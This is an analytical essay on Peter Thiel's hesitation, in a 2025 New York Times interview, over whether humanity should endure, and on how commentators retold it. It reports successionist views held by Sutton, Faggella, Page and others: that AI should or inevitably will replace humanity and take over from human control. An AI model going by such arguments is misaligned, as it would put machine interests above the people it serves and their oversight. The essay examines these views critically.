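# Peter Thiel's 2025 hesitation over whether the human race should endure, and the reaction to it

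## What was Thiel asked, and what did he answer?

On 26 June 2025, *The New York Times* published an interview in which its columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated. Douthat remarked on the hesitation twice, then asked more bluntly whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes. The exchange takes up a few lines of a long conversation about economic stagnation, artificial intelligence (AI), politics and the Bible, and people have argued about it ever since.

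Thiel, then 57, co-founded the payments company PayPal and ran it until eBay bought it in 2002. He was also the first outside investor in Facebook, and Forbes estimated his fortune at $20.8 billion, according to Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*. He also co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments and comes up later in the interview. He backed Donald Trump in 2016, when even billionaires who shared his politics held back, as Heer (2025) recalled in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*. He was also an important patron of Vice President JD Vance. He calls himself a "small-o orthodox Christian", according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025).

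Douthat is a conservative and a Catholic convert who has written books on religion and American decline, including *The Decadent Society* (2020). The interview was an episode of *Interesting Times*, a podcast he began hosting for the *Times* opinion section in 2025 to explore the New Right and wider changes in American politics. He was not a hostile interviewer. Alexander Stern noted in the Catholic magazine *Commonweal* that Douthat shares, at least in outline, Thiel's belief that society has nearly come to a standstill.

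### Stagnation and the case for AI

That belief is Thiel's stagnation thesis, the claim that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. He had argued this for years. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, he recalled that in the late 1960s "technology" would have meant rockets, aerospace and the green revolution in farming, a much wider field than the software industry where he made his money.

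In a 2011 essay for *National Review*, Thiel suggested using incomes to judge scientific progress, which is harder to measure. In the passage that Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quoted, he argued roughly that scientific advances should make people richer, so if incomes have barely risen, science may have barely advanced either. He acknowledged that other factors can cancel the gains. Incomes could therefore stagnate even if science were advancing quickly.

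Thiel told Douthat that culture was to blame for the stagnation. In his account, the hippies won and progress stopped when Woodstock began, three weeks after Americans landed on the moon in July 1969. He also said that Eric Schmidt, Marc Andreessen and Jeff Bezos, all from the technology business, had rejected the stagnation thesis in debates with him between 2012 and 2014 but had since come some way towards it. Heer, who writes for the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, does not find the idea of a slowdown absurd, and notes that the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner also date a long downturn from the early 1970s. But he rejects Thiel's explanation and remedy. He argues that Reagan and Thatcher won, not the hippies, and that decades of the deregulation and low taxes Thiel favours have left the stagnation, by Thiel's own account, as bad as ever.

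AI is the obvious exception to the stagnation Thiel describes, but in the interview he was less enthusiastic about it than one might expect from an AI investor. He estimated that AI is roughly as big as the internet was in the late 1990s, which is a modest claim because he thinks the stagnation lasted right through the internet boom. Douthat then asked whether AI might stagnate too, and turn out highly intelligent but creative only in a conformist way. Complex reported that Thiel said people should try AI anyway, because the alternative is "total stagnation". The internet may have disappointed, but the world might have been worse without it. He saw the fact that everybody talks about nothing but AI as an unspoken admission that little else is progressing.

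This is an argument by elimination. It doesn't need AI to be wonderful, or even especially safe, only better than nothing happening at all.

### The exchange

Douthat then said that many people deeply involved in AI see it as a mechanism for transhumanism, and expect it to lead either to a successor species or to some merger of mind and machine.

Two different ideas sit in that remark. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change their own bodies and minds profoundly, for example to escape ageing and death. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives a sense of the range: indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, mathematical ability to rival John von Neumann's. Successionism is the view that AI may or should replace humanity as its rightful heir, even if humans die out. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, collected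 several examples of it, under a harsher name:

- Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco in June 2025 on the "Worthy Successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly let it, and not humanity, decide the future of life.
- Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is on Torres's account another believer, for whom digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.
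- The philosopher Derek Shiller reasons from scarcity. If the resources that keep human beings alive could one day support artificial creatures with better lives, then the kind thing to do is to make our children artificial.

A person can easily hold the transhumanist view without the successionist one. Someone who hopes to live for a thousand years does not seem to be hoping to be replaced by a machine. Douthat put the two ideas to Thiel together, with "successor species", which belongs with successionism, and "merger of mind and machine", which is closer to transhumanism.

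Without waiting for an answer, Douthat asked whether all this was irrelevant fantasy or hype, whether people were raising money by pretending that they would build a machine god, and whether it was delusion or something Thiel worried about. Thiel replied, "Um, yeah." That fits the question about worry best, but it could also answer most of the others, and Douthat did not ask which he meant.

Douthat said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, and added "right?", more as a prompt for agreement than as an open question. Thiel said "Uh," and Douthat told him that he was hesitating. Thiel said that he didn't know, and twice began "I would" without finishing. Douthat interrupted again, saying "This is a long hesitation!" Thiel said there were "so many questions implicit in this." Douthat then changed the question from what Thiel would prefer to whether the human race should survive.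 Thiel said "Yes," and Douthat said "OK."

That is the wording of the *Times*, which calls its text an edited transcript, and Heer reproduces it. The spoken exchange seems to have differed slightly. Complex, reporting on the podcast, quoted Douthat's question as starting "You would prefer", without the "I think" of the printed text. So did the transcript of Onishi (2025), in *Brad Unfiltered*, a livestream in which the scholar of religion Brad Onishi played a clip of the exchange. Either way, the question assumes that Thiel will say yes. The livestream transcript also has Thiel saying "Yes, I don't know" near the start, but it attributes one of Douthat's lines to Thiel and breaks off before the final answer, so it is poor evidence that he said yes early on.

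The only published figure for the length of Thiel's pause is twenty seconds, given by *Awake O Sleeper* in the Christian magazine Comment. That figure covers everything from Thiel's first "Uh" to the "But" that followed his yes. Thiel spoke five times in that span and Douthat four, so any silences were each much shorter than twenty seconds. Comment also marks a further pause just before the "Yes", which the edited text does not show. The length of the hesitation is therefore not established, and twenty seconds is only a loose upper limit.

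### What Thiel said next

After the "But", Thiel said that he would also like us "to radically solve these problems", and he soon made clear that he meant the body and its death. He described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural human body into an immortal one. He compared this with cross-dressing and with surgery to change a person's sex organs, and complained that both change too little. "We want more transformation than that," he said in the passage Torres quotes, and he asked for a technology that would let people change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

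Thiel then made the same complaint about transhumanism. He said that, by the standards of orthodox Christianity, transhumanists are also too modest, because they would change only the body, and the soul needs transforming too. In his argument, surgery alters part of the body, transhumanism would alter all of it, and Christianity calls for changing the soul as well. He criticizes both surgery and transhumanism for lacking ambition and never objects that they are unnatural.

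Douthat interrupted to object that Christians hope to receive a perfected body and soul through God's grace, and that a person who tries to achieve them alone with a lot of machines is likely to end up as a character in a dystopia. Stern, who was impatient with both men, called this a quibble with an incoherent theology. The objection seems more serious than that, because the two men disagreed about who should transform human beings, not about whether the mortal body is their final form. If Douthat is right that the transformation must come from God, Thiel can't cite Christianity in support of a research programme.

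Today's transhumanists also disappointed Thiel on purely physical grounds. Stern reports that he lamented how few Millennials dream of living for ever. Uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, did not appeal to him as a substitute. "I'd rather have my body," he said, and he did not want to be replaced by a program that merely simulated him. This was his clearest statement in the interview about the machine futures Douthat had described, and it suggests he did not want them, at least for himself. Torres, a severe critic of his transhumanism, grants that Thiel does not appear to endorse replacing people with separate AIs.

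### The Antichrist

In *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel*, Douthat turned to the future of the human race about 35 minutes into the recording and to the Antichrist about eight minutes later. In Christian prophecy, the Antichrist rises up against Christ before the end of the world. Thiel uses the name for a danger he thinks people neglect, a totalitarian world state or its leader.

His argument starts by accepting that nuclear war, AI, pandemics and climate change might each bring a catastrophe. Frightened people look for somebody to prevent it. Thiel told Douthat that the default political answer to all such existential risks is "one-world governance", a remark Lonsdale quotes in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. A government able to hold back dangerous technology everywhere would need power over everyone, and nobody would be left outside to resist it. Thiel therefore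 predicts that the ruler of such a government would win power by talking about Armageddon and existential risk "nonstop".

Thiel had worked out this argument well before he met Douthat. In a 2024 clip that Onishi played, he presents it as fixing a plot hole. In older stories, the Antichrist took over the world with hypnotic speeches that no one could remember afterwards, which barely explains why people submitted. After 1945 people had weapons that could end civilisation, and fear of those weapons supplies a motive. Peter Robinson, who questioned Thiel on the subject that year in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, has summed up the argument with the two sea monsters of the *Odyssey*. Everyone steers away from Scylla, which is Armageddon, but too few people watch for Charybdis, which is world government. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that sets out Thiel's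 thinking, quotes that summary and explains its practical implication, that people should accept somewhat more risk from new technologies in exchange for growth. This connects the Antichrist argument to the stagnation thesis, because Thiel thinks a world that puts safety first is both stagnant and easy to rule.

Thiel told Douthat that he could imagine a Dr Strangelove-style mad scientist taking over the world in the 17th century, but that today the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg was far likelier to do so. Douthat objected that Thunberg was on a boat in the Mediterranean, protesting against Israel. Heer took Thiel's remark to mean that Thunberg literally is the Antichrist, which is more than Thiel said. Reason noted that Thiel did not name an Antichrist in his San Francisco lectures that autumn either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, traced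 the argument through those lectures, a repeat of them in Rome and two essays in the religious journal *First Things*. By July 2026 the argument included Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as "legionnaires", people who mean no harm but unwittingly help to build the institutions a tyrant would need.

Lichtenberg's main criticism is that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel, though he allows that the theology may be sincere. Thiel's argument could still be sound even if it is convenient for him, but it depends most on the step from cooperation to tyranny, for which he has little evidence. He distrusts arrangements like the Paris Agreement on climate change and the European Union's AI Act, but neither has produced anything like a world state, so his case rests on what they might become.

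Douthat also asked about Thiel's investments in AI, military technology and Palantir's surveillance tools. He asked whether an Antichrist who came to power on the fear of technology would stop all further progress but keep what Palantir had already built. It would be an irony of history, he suggested, if the man who warned of the Antichrist accidentally hastened the arrival. Thiel answered that there were many different scenarios, and that "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." Douthat said he didn't think so either, and that he only wanted to know how the world would come to submit to permanent authoritarian rule. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, a hostile commentary that quotes these lines, complains that Thiel sidestepped the question. He did sidestep it, because he answered about his intentions when Douthat had asked about an accident.

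## What could the hesitation have meant?

Four explanations of the hesitation are worth testing. Thiel may not care whether humanity dies out, or may even welcome it. He may want people to change so much that he was unsure what would still count as the human race. He may want AI to replace people. Or he may just stall before answering, as he does on other subjects. More than one could be true, and the pause alone isn't enough to distinguish them because each would produce one.

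Thiel's eventual "Yes" never quite answered the question he had hesitated over. Douthat first asked what Thiel would prefer and then asked what should happen, and people often think that something should happen without much wanting it. Douthat also changed the verb from "endure", which suggests lasting in something like the present form, to "survive", which requires less, just as a firm can survive a merger that leaves little of it recognisable.

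He was also speaking on a recording, to an interviewer who had twice remarked on the delay. Almost anybody in that position would say yes, whatever they believed. The answer shows that Thiel was unwilling to argue for human extinction in public, which some people are willing to do. We can't tell from it what he would have said if the interviewer hadn't pressed him, or whom he counted as human.

### Indifference to extinction

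Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* takes the pause at face value and says Thiel was "genuinely weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction" against some theoretical alternative. It grants that he was thoughtful and said nothing overtly monstrous, but objects that a man with enormous wealth and influence was treating the survival of the species as an abstract puzzle.

Techdirt makes a claim about what Thiel was thinking, which no listener could observe. He would have sounded much the same for those few seconds whether he was weighing up extinction or wondering what "the human race" covers. Techdirt's reading does have some support, since Thiel said "I don't know" to a question most people would find easy.

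Thiel's earlier statements are evidence against the idea that he was indifferent to human survival. Onishi discusses "The Straussian Moment", an essay Thiel wrote in 2004 with the September 11 attacks in mind. In it, Thiel considered the ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German political theorist and later a Nazi, who saw politics as a struggle between friends and enemies. According to Onishi, Thiel accepted much of this view but rejected it as a guide to action because it would lead to limitless destruction in a world with nuclear weapons. In October 2024, Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people should take the apocalyptic potential of nuclear weapons and AI seriously. He also told the podcaster Joe Rogan, in an exchange reproduced in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, that military competition with China would make AI "even more dangerous".

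All of these remarks concern violent catastrophes, though, which might well kill Thiel too. They don't show that he would mind if humanity died out painlessly some centuries from now. Onishi doubts that Thiel has any interest in being a hero for humanity, and thinks the path he imagines is for himself and a few others. Douthat could have tested whether Thiel cares about humanity's survival by asking about an end in which nobody suffers and nothing comes afterwards. An indifferent person wouldn't mind that end, but a transhumanist should object at once, because it would rule out immortal people too.

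### What counts as the human race

While he was still hesitating, Thiel explained that the question contained many others. Douthat had just mentioned a successor species and a merger of mind and machine, and as soon as Thiel said yes, he began talking about transforming the body and the soul. The evangelical Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood (CBMW, 2025) quoted those later lines with approval, as a recognition that Christianity promises "nothing short of total transformation". If total transformation is the goal, it is reasonable to wonder whether the human race would still exist afterward.

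Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which the human species dies out whether or not it leaves successors, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves none.

Suppose that a treatment stops ageing and gives people new bodies and far more capable minds, and that over a century everyone alive chooses to take it and nobody dies. People end up so different from their former selves that no biologist would class them as *Homo sapiens*. By Torres's definitions, this is terminal extinction, because the species is gone, but not final extinction, because the posthumans are its successors. The human race has endured if the phrase means the people, all of whom are still alive, but not if it means the species. Biologists call a milder form of this puzzle pseudoextinction, in which a species disappears by evolving into another one.

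Torres thinks that transhumanists exploit this ambiguity. They define "humanity" to include its posthuman descendants, so they can say they oppose human extinction while expecting *Homo sapiens* to vanish. Outsiders agree because they assume that "humanity" means the species. On this argument, Thiel's "Yes" could be sincere and still mean something that most listeners would reject. Torres therefore counts Thiel's transhumanism as pro-extinctionist, even though it would keep human beings biological.

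Transhumanists reply that changing people is not the same as ending them. A woman of sixty has a very different body and mind from the baby she was, but nobody says the baby died. If people choose each change, and the same person wakes up after each one, it is hard to identify a moment when anyone ceased to exist.

This reply seems right about the case above, and it shows a limit in Torres's terms. If every human being died and machines carried on alone, that would also be terminal extinction without final extinction, provided the machines count as successors. The two terms therefore put a future in which everybody dies in the same class as one in which nobody does. They help show that Douthat's question was ambiguous, but not that the future Thiel wants is bad.

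Torres has a stronger case about people who would refuse the treatment. Torres compares transhumanists with the eugenicists of the 20th century, who wanted some groups to dominate others, and expects *Homo sapiens* to end up "disempowered, marginalized, and eventually eliminated". Thiel talked about people being able to change themselves, which sounds optional. But an unmodified minority living alongside immortals with better minds might not keep much power for long, and Thiel did not discuss what would happen to that minority.

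The definitional reading has its own weakness, because it is so convenient for Thiel. He could have asked for a definition if he needed one. Instead, he twice started to say "I would", which is how people begin to state a preference, and he explained what he had in mind only after the difficult question was over. Even so, this reading explains more of the record than indifference does, since it covers the remark about implicit questions and the turn to transformation as well as the pause. An interviewer could test it by asking Thiel whether he would mind if there were no *Homo sapiens* in five hundred years, provided that everyone had chosen to become something else. He should find that question easy to answer if the definition was his only difficulty.

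### Replacement by AI

Some people in Thiel's world want AI to take over from humanity, so it is not far-fetched to suspect that he does too. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told Vox, in remarks that Torres quotes, that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. He said some of them object to having a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world. Lanier named nobody, so it is hard to know how common these views are.

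The account of Larry Page's views is also second-hand. His line about digital life and cosmic evolution is the physicist Max Tegmark's summary, in *Life 3.0* (2017), of what Page argued to Elon Musk at a party. In Tegmark's telling, Page thought that digital minds should be free and that the outcome would almost certainly be good, and he accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring carbon-based life over silicon-based life.

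Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave a talk in 2023 called "AI Succession". He argued that power will inevitably pass from human beings to AI, and that people should prepare for the change and not fear or resist it. Faggella goes further, calling the creation of a worthy successor the "great (and ultimately, only) moral aim" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at every kind of task. By his own account, AI founders and researchers from all the top Western laboratories came to his San Francisco symposium, though those who attended didn't necessarily accept its thesis.

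Thiel doesn't sound much like these men. Sutton and Faggella argue openly for the view that Thiel would have been hiding on this reading. Thiel volunteered that he would rather keep his body, and even Torres, who had every reason to add him to the list, stopped short of it. The only evidence left for this reading is that he invests in AI and that he hesitated just after Douthat had mentioned a successor species. That evidence is thin, and this explanation has the least support of the four. It would be much stronger if Thiel, like Shiller, said that an AI's interests could outweigh those of the people it displaced.

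A person can also help to bring about an outcome without wanting it, so Thiel's record on AI safety matters more than the pause. He was one of the most important early donors to the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By the mid-2000s, when Thiel began donating, the institute was working on how to make sure that a superintelligent AI would be good for humanity. His donations show that he took superintelligence seriously, and they make it unlikely that he was indifferent to how it turned out. But the institute's researchers hoped for a good superintelligence as well as fearing a bad one, so the donations do not show that he ever wanted to slow AI down.

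He has since turned against the movement he helped to fund. *EA as Antichrist* quotes him saying that the Antichrist probably presents as "a great humanitarian" and as an effective altruist. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and their movement has put a lot of money into AI safety. Lichtenberg describes a second essay in *First Things*, which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe, in which the Antichrist is a kindly administrator who talks about safety, ethics and global coordination.

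At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, Thiel said that Pope Leo XIV had unwittingly become a "Chinese communist agent" by urging AI regulation, according to Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. Thiel had treated rivalry with China as a reason to worry about AI when he spoke to Rogan, but in Aspen he treated it as a reason not to regulate AI. That October he gave another series of lectures on the Antichrist. According to VisuNews (2026), in *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, a hostile report by someone in the audience, he argued that the atom bomb made people afraid of science, that a class of managers emerged to handle that fear, and that Yudkowsky and people like him have halted AI development.

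This turn reveals little about what he thinks of human survival. Someone who wanted people to die out would oppose AI safety, but so would someone who thought safety measures would do more harm than the dangers they were meant to prevent. Thiel consistently gives the second reason. He says that the safety movement leads to stagnation and tyranny, and that both are bad because of what they do to human beings. His policy may still be reckless. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, discouraging regulation makes human extinction more likely, whatever Thiel prefers.

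### A habit of stalling

The dullest explanation is that Thiel talks like this. The *Times* transcript also has him saying "Um" when Douthat asks about Trump's first term, sighing at the question of whether AI could deepen the stagnation, and pausing over whether God controls history. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, records one more pause, when Douthat asked whether the Antichrist would use the tools that Thiel is building. (Its account of the survival question is unreliable, because it places that question after the Antichrist discussion and gives an answer that conflicts with the published "Yes".)

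In the podcast episode *Steelmanning Peter Thiel*, Read and the writer John Ganz discuss Thiel's habit of steelmanning, which means stating a view in its strongest form, usually before arguing against it. They think the practice has damaged his ability to answer questions, even from friendly interviewers. If so, Thiel may have hesitated over a simple question because he was looking for the best case on each side. A VisuNews reporter had a similar impression of the October 2026 lectures and thought Thiel was hedging about who the Antichrist might be.

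Onishi, who has watched a lot of Thiel, agrees that hemming and hawing is "kind of what he does". He adds, "But this is bad", and says Thiel seemed far more at ease with Armageddon and the Antichrist than with humanity's survival.

This pause could still mean something even though Thiel has stalled on other questions, because those were awkward for him in particular. He had backed Trump, he invests in AI, and he believes that people make history freely, which is hard to reconcile with a God who controls it. If he stalls when the expected answer doesn't quite match what he thinks, the habit explains how he hesitated here but not why. Timing his answers to questions he has no reason to find difficult would test this. If he takes just as long over those, the pause means very little. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Until someone does, the most likely explanation is that Thiel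 talks slowly and was thinking about definitions, though indifference is still possible.

Thiel does not appear to have explained the pause since. Douthat discussed the interview on *The Remnant*, a podcast from the conservative outlet The Dispatch, and on the Crooked Media podcast Offline. According to its description, the Offline episode, *Peter Thiel's Antichrist, JD Vance's Split with the Pope* (2025), covers his view of Thiel's "misanthropic comments", but neither programme's description includes his interpretation of the pause.

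## Who spread the exchange, and what did they make of it?

The exchange was first reported as news, and within ten months a well-known AI campaigner was citing it as evidence that the technology industry no longer values human beings. Most people who repeated it changed the question Thiel had hesitated over, and several left out his answer.

### The first weeks

Complex ran a short report without comment. It included the stagnation argument that led up to the question and Thiel's answer, "Yes". But the headline said Thiel hesitated over whether the human race should survive, and the article said Douthat "asked again" when he put that question, though he was asking it for the first time. Thiel had hesitated over the earlier question, whether he would prefer the human race to endure, so Complex's version sounds worse than what happened. Most later retellings make the same mistake.

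On 30 June, four days after the interview came out, Heer used it in *The Nation* to write about a whole class of people. The magazine subtitled his article "Peter Thiel and his friends feel they no longer belong to our species." Heer sees Thiel as a trendsetter among rich reactionaries. Thiel backed Trump in 2016, hoping at least to start a conversation about why progress had stalled. He now calls that hope "a preposterous fantasy", but much of the Silicon Valley elite has since moved toward Trump too. Thiel told Douthat that this move was "deeply linked" to his peers' second thoughts about stagnation. Heer thinks Thiel has won them over to his broader analysis, even if they are more careful about how closely they associate with Trump.

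This is decent evidence that Thiel's economics and politics have spread, but much weaker evidence that his hesitation about human survival has. A billionaire can think that growth has slowed, vote for Trump and still want the human race to go on for ever. Heer wrote in the plural, so his claim needs evidence of what the others think about humanity.

In a Techdirt essay, the former technology executive Mike Brock writes about Thiel's manner more than any one statement. He argues that Thiel "loves ideas more than people". He calls the pause "computational delay", but his main evidence is how Thiel explained his support for Trump. Thiel had thought that Trump had about an even chance of winning, and that nobody would be angry with him for his support if Trump lost. Brock says Thiel treated the decision as a hedge fund treats a position, without considering the people who would have to live under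 the new government. He expects that if Thiel does destroy something, it will be by accident, because Thiel would rather be right about a disaster than prevent it.

The Trump calculation is better evidence of detachment than the pause, because Thiel described the reasoning himself. But it doesn't establish the "elegant nihilism" Brock ends with. Thiel was working out what he personally stood to lose, so ordinary selfishness would explain the calculation just as well. Brock also leaves out Thiel's "Yes", but including it wouldn't have weakened his complaint, which is about how Thiel thinks rather than the answer he reached.

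Some of Techdirt's readers took Thiel's side, or at least objected to Brock's. One anonymous commenter suggested that some people can't turn this kind of thinking off and must choose between discussing their thoughts honestly and impersonating a "typical" person. That is a fair defence of thinking aloud, and it fits Thiel's habit of looking for the best case on each side. Another commenter asked why the existence of the human race should take priority over thinking through complex problems together. That position is harder to defend, because people can't think together unless they exist. The comment that readers marked as insightful was a passage from a Terry Pratchett novel in which sin starts with treating people as things.

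On 11 July *Hard Fork*, *The New York Times*'s technology podcast, rebroadcast the interview. The same day Torres published the fullest retelling, as part of an argument that transhumanists favour the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. The retelling included Douthat's remark about a successor species, the exchange itself and some of Thiel's follow-up about transforming the body and the soul.

Torres presents Thiel as a man who wants to replace the species. Torres's quotation stops where Thiel asks for a technology that can change "your whole body" and leaves out what he said about the soul within a minute or so of that request. The Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood liked the remarks about the soul and presented Thiel as someone who had noticed something true about salvation.

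### From news to character reference

By autumn, writers could mention the pause without explaining it. The World of Weird Things blog post *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (1 October 2025) introduces Thiel as "the misanthrope" who hesitated over whether humanity should survive, then turns to his lectures on the Antichrist. It doesn't mention his "Yes" or the follow-up.

The post then asks what stagnation Thiel can possibly mean, given robotic space probes, cloning and gene editing. The only answer its writer can think of is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligent AI punishes everyone who failed to speed up its creation. The post cites no remark by Thiel showing that he believes this, but readers who have just seen him presented as a misanthrope may be less likely to look for one.

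Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, from around March 2026, was more careful with the words. It printed the exchange in full, down to Douthat's "OK", and put it beside remarks by three other men as signs of a "misanthropic drift" among the people who control AI:

- Elon Musk wrote in 2025 that humanity increasingly looks like "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. A year earlier he had predicted that less than 1% of intelligence would eventually be biological, and that it might serve as a backstop.
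- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was defending the energy that AI consumes at a summit in India. He said that training a human takes a lot of energy too, about twenty years of life and all the food a person eats in that time.
- Larry Page argued for digital life at the party that Max Tegmark describes.

These remarks have less in common than Oligarch Watch suggests. Together they make the four men seem to share a creed, but only Page says that the change would be good, and his remark is second-hand. Musk was making a forecast, which doesn't mean he welcomed the outcome, and at the party he was the one defending human beings. Altman's comparison is chilly, but it concerns electricity, and someone could make it and still want people to live long lives. Thiel hesitated and then said that humanity should survive.

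The essay also misreads Thiel, though it quotes him correctly. It says he advocated "blending humanity with machines" to create a superior race, citing his lines about an immortal body and about changing the heart, the mind and the whole body. None of those lines mentions a machine. The merger of mind and machine was Douthat's phrase, and when uploading came up later, Thiel said he would rather have his body.

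### Tristan Harris

Tristan Harris was a design ethicist at Google before he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of social media and now of AI. Many people know him from the social media documentary *The Social Dilemma*. He came to the exchange fairly late, in a long interview with Steven Bartlett on *The Diary of a CEO* on 27 November 2025. The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript. Harris never mentions Thiel, although much of the interview is about whether powerful people in AI care if humanity survives.

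Harris's evidence then was mostly private. A friend who had interviewed people at the top of the AI companies reported that, when pressed, they fell back on saying that digital life would inevitably replace biological life and that this was a good thing anyway. Harris had also heard of a co-founder of a leading company who would accept a 20% chance of everyone dying for an 80% chance of utopia. He named neither the friend nor the co-founder, but he did name Page, whose reported views were also hearsay, and Richard Sutton, whose talk on AI succession is public.

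The Thiel clip would appeal to someone with this evidence because Thiel is famous, the question was short, and anyone can watch him struggle with it. Sutton's talk is much better evidence that some AI researchers accept the end of human control, because Sutton argues for it, but the talk takes longer to explain. Thiel doesn't run an AI laboratory, so the clip is at most evidence about an investor, whereas Harris's argument concerns the people building the systems.

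Harris cited the exchange on Chris Williamson's podcast, *Modern Wisdom*, in an episode dated 2 April 2026. He had been explaining the "intelligence curse", an idea from an essay that Luke Drago co-wrote. The argument is that governments funded by AI would have as little reason to invest in their people as governments funded by oil. Harris then quoted Altman on the energy it takes to grow a human, and said that people start to lose value once others measure them by economic output. His next example was Douthat's question, which he worded as "Should the human species survive? Should it endure?" He said that Thiel "stutters for 17 seconds", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026). Like the twenty seconds in *Comment*, that figure can't be the length of one silence, because Douthat kept talking.

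Later in the episode, Harris said that Thiel calls critics of AI the Antichrist because he knows that AI is the real Antichrist. Harris offered nothing to support this claim, which also implies that Thiel is lying about the subject he has lectured on most. The simpler explanation is that Thiel means what he says.

### Williamson's defence

When Harris brought up the seventeen seconds, Williamson asked whether he had seen the full clip. Williamson said it had gone "super viral", without giving viewing figures, but "made complete sense" to him in context. He said he had met Thiel a couple of times but was no Thiel evangelist. As he remembered it, Thiel had been talking about suffering, and the question was whether people should endure with all their pain or use transhumanism to escape it.

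They then played the clip with about two minutes of what came before. This excerpt covered Thiel's case for AI over stagnation, Douthat's remark about a successor species, the hesitation, the "Yes" and the start of the follow-up. Williamson wondered whether they should have started earlier, but then conceded, "That doesn't look great," and said several times that Harris was right.

Williamson conceded more than he had to. He was wrong about the order, since Thiel hadn't been discussing suffering when Douthat asked the question. He seems to have mistaken a version of the follow-up, in which Thiel talked about escaping the mortal body, for the lead-up. He could still have used it to argue that Thiel had paused over what counts as the human race. Harris answered that Thiel had faced "a very simple question", and Williamson didn't ask Harris what he meant by the human species.

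The episode is evidence against the claim that the clip looks bad only because people cut it short. A host inclined to be fair to Thiel watched it with the context restored and still thought it looked bad. He is only one viewer, though, and his guest had already told him what to see in it.

The Singju Post's transcript doesn't separate the clip from the conversation, and it mistakenly divides Thiel's and Douthat's lines between the two men in the studio. As a result, the transcript has Tristan Harris asking whether the human race should survive and then answering "Yes".

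### The second telling

In the *Making Sense* episode dated 10 April, the host, the author Sam Harris, said that he meets people in technology who can't say whether it would be bad if machines destroyed everyone and our descendants were robots, perhaps without consciousness. Tristan Harris replied that "you get a semblance of that" from Thiel. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2026), he gave the question as "Should the human species endure?" and repeated the seventeen-second figure, but didn't mention the "Yes" or the follow-up. He concluded that competition has trained people in the industry to reason like machines, which he called "an active devaluing of being human", and then moved on to Altman's remark about energy.

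By then he had watched the clip with Williamson, including Thiel's "Yes". "Semblance" is a mild word, and he may have meant only that the pause reminded him of the attitude Sam Harris had described. But that attitude was indifference to replacement by robots, and AI replacing people is the least supported explanation for Thiel's hesitation. Sam Harris's episode, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, lists "the psychology of tech CEOs indifferent to extinction risk" among its topics. A listener who knew the exchange only from this conversation would probably assume that description fit Thiel, and would not know that he had answered the question.

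### What the retellings kept

| Date | Who retold it | The "Yes" | The follow-up | What the exchange was meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Complex | Kept | Dropped | Nothing beyond the news |
| 30 June 2025 | Heer | Kept | Unconfirmed | Billionaires are abandoning humanity |
| Summer 2025 | Techdirt | Dropped | Dropped | Thiel cares more about ideas than people |
| 11 July 2025 | Torres | Kept | Kept in part | Transhumanists favour the end of *Homo sapiens* |
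| 1 October 2025 | World of Weird Things | Dropped | Dropped | Thiel is a misanthrope |
| About March 2026 | Oligarch Watch | Kept | Kept in part | The richest men in technology look down on humanity |
| 2 April 2026 | Tristan Harris, *Modern Wisdom* | Dropped, then heard in the clip | Dropped, then heard in part | AI leads people to stop valuing humans |
| 10 April 2026 | Tristan Harris, *Making Sense* | Dropped | Dropped | The industry devalues being human |

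Thiel was slow to say that humanity should survive, and people had reason to discuss his hesitation. But accounts that leave out his "Yes" give the impression that he refused to say it.

The follow-up weakens the charge that Thiel is indifferent, but Torres also draws most of the case against him from it. A critic who wanted to attack Thiel accurately would do better to quote it than to leave it out.

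Harris changed "human race" to "human species," which settles the point that may have made Thiel hesitate. A transhumanist can pause over whether "the human race" includes transformed people, but if asked about the species, he would more or less have to say no.

Harris may well believe that the "Yes" counts for little because Douthat had to press for it, and that the hesitation was the honest part. But listeners can only judge that if they know Thiel answered, and Harris could easily have told them by adding "before he said yes."

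## Does exposing such views change what people think?

Nobody appears to have published a poll or message test that used the Thiel clip. A message test is an experiment that shows people different messages at random and compares their opinions afterwards. Any answer has to come from research on related questions.

Exposure could have three separate effects: more people might learn that some technologists would accept the end of humanity, people might trust the leaders of AI companies less, or they might support different policies, such as stricter regulation. Someone appalled by Thiel's pause may already have wanted strict regulation, in which case the clip changes only their opinion of Thiel.

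### Messages about risk and about motives

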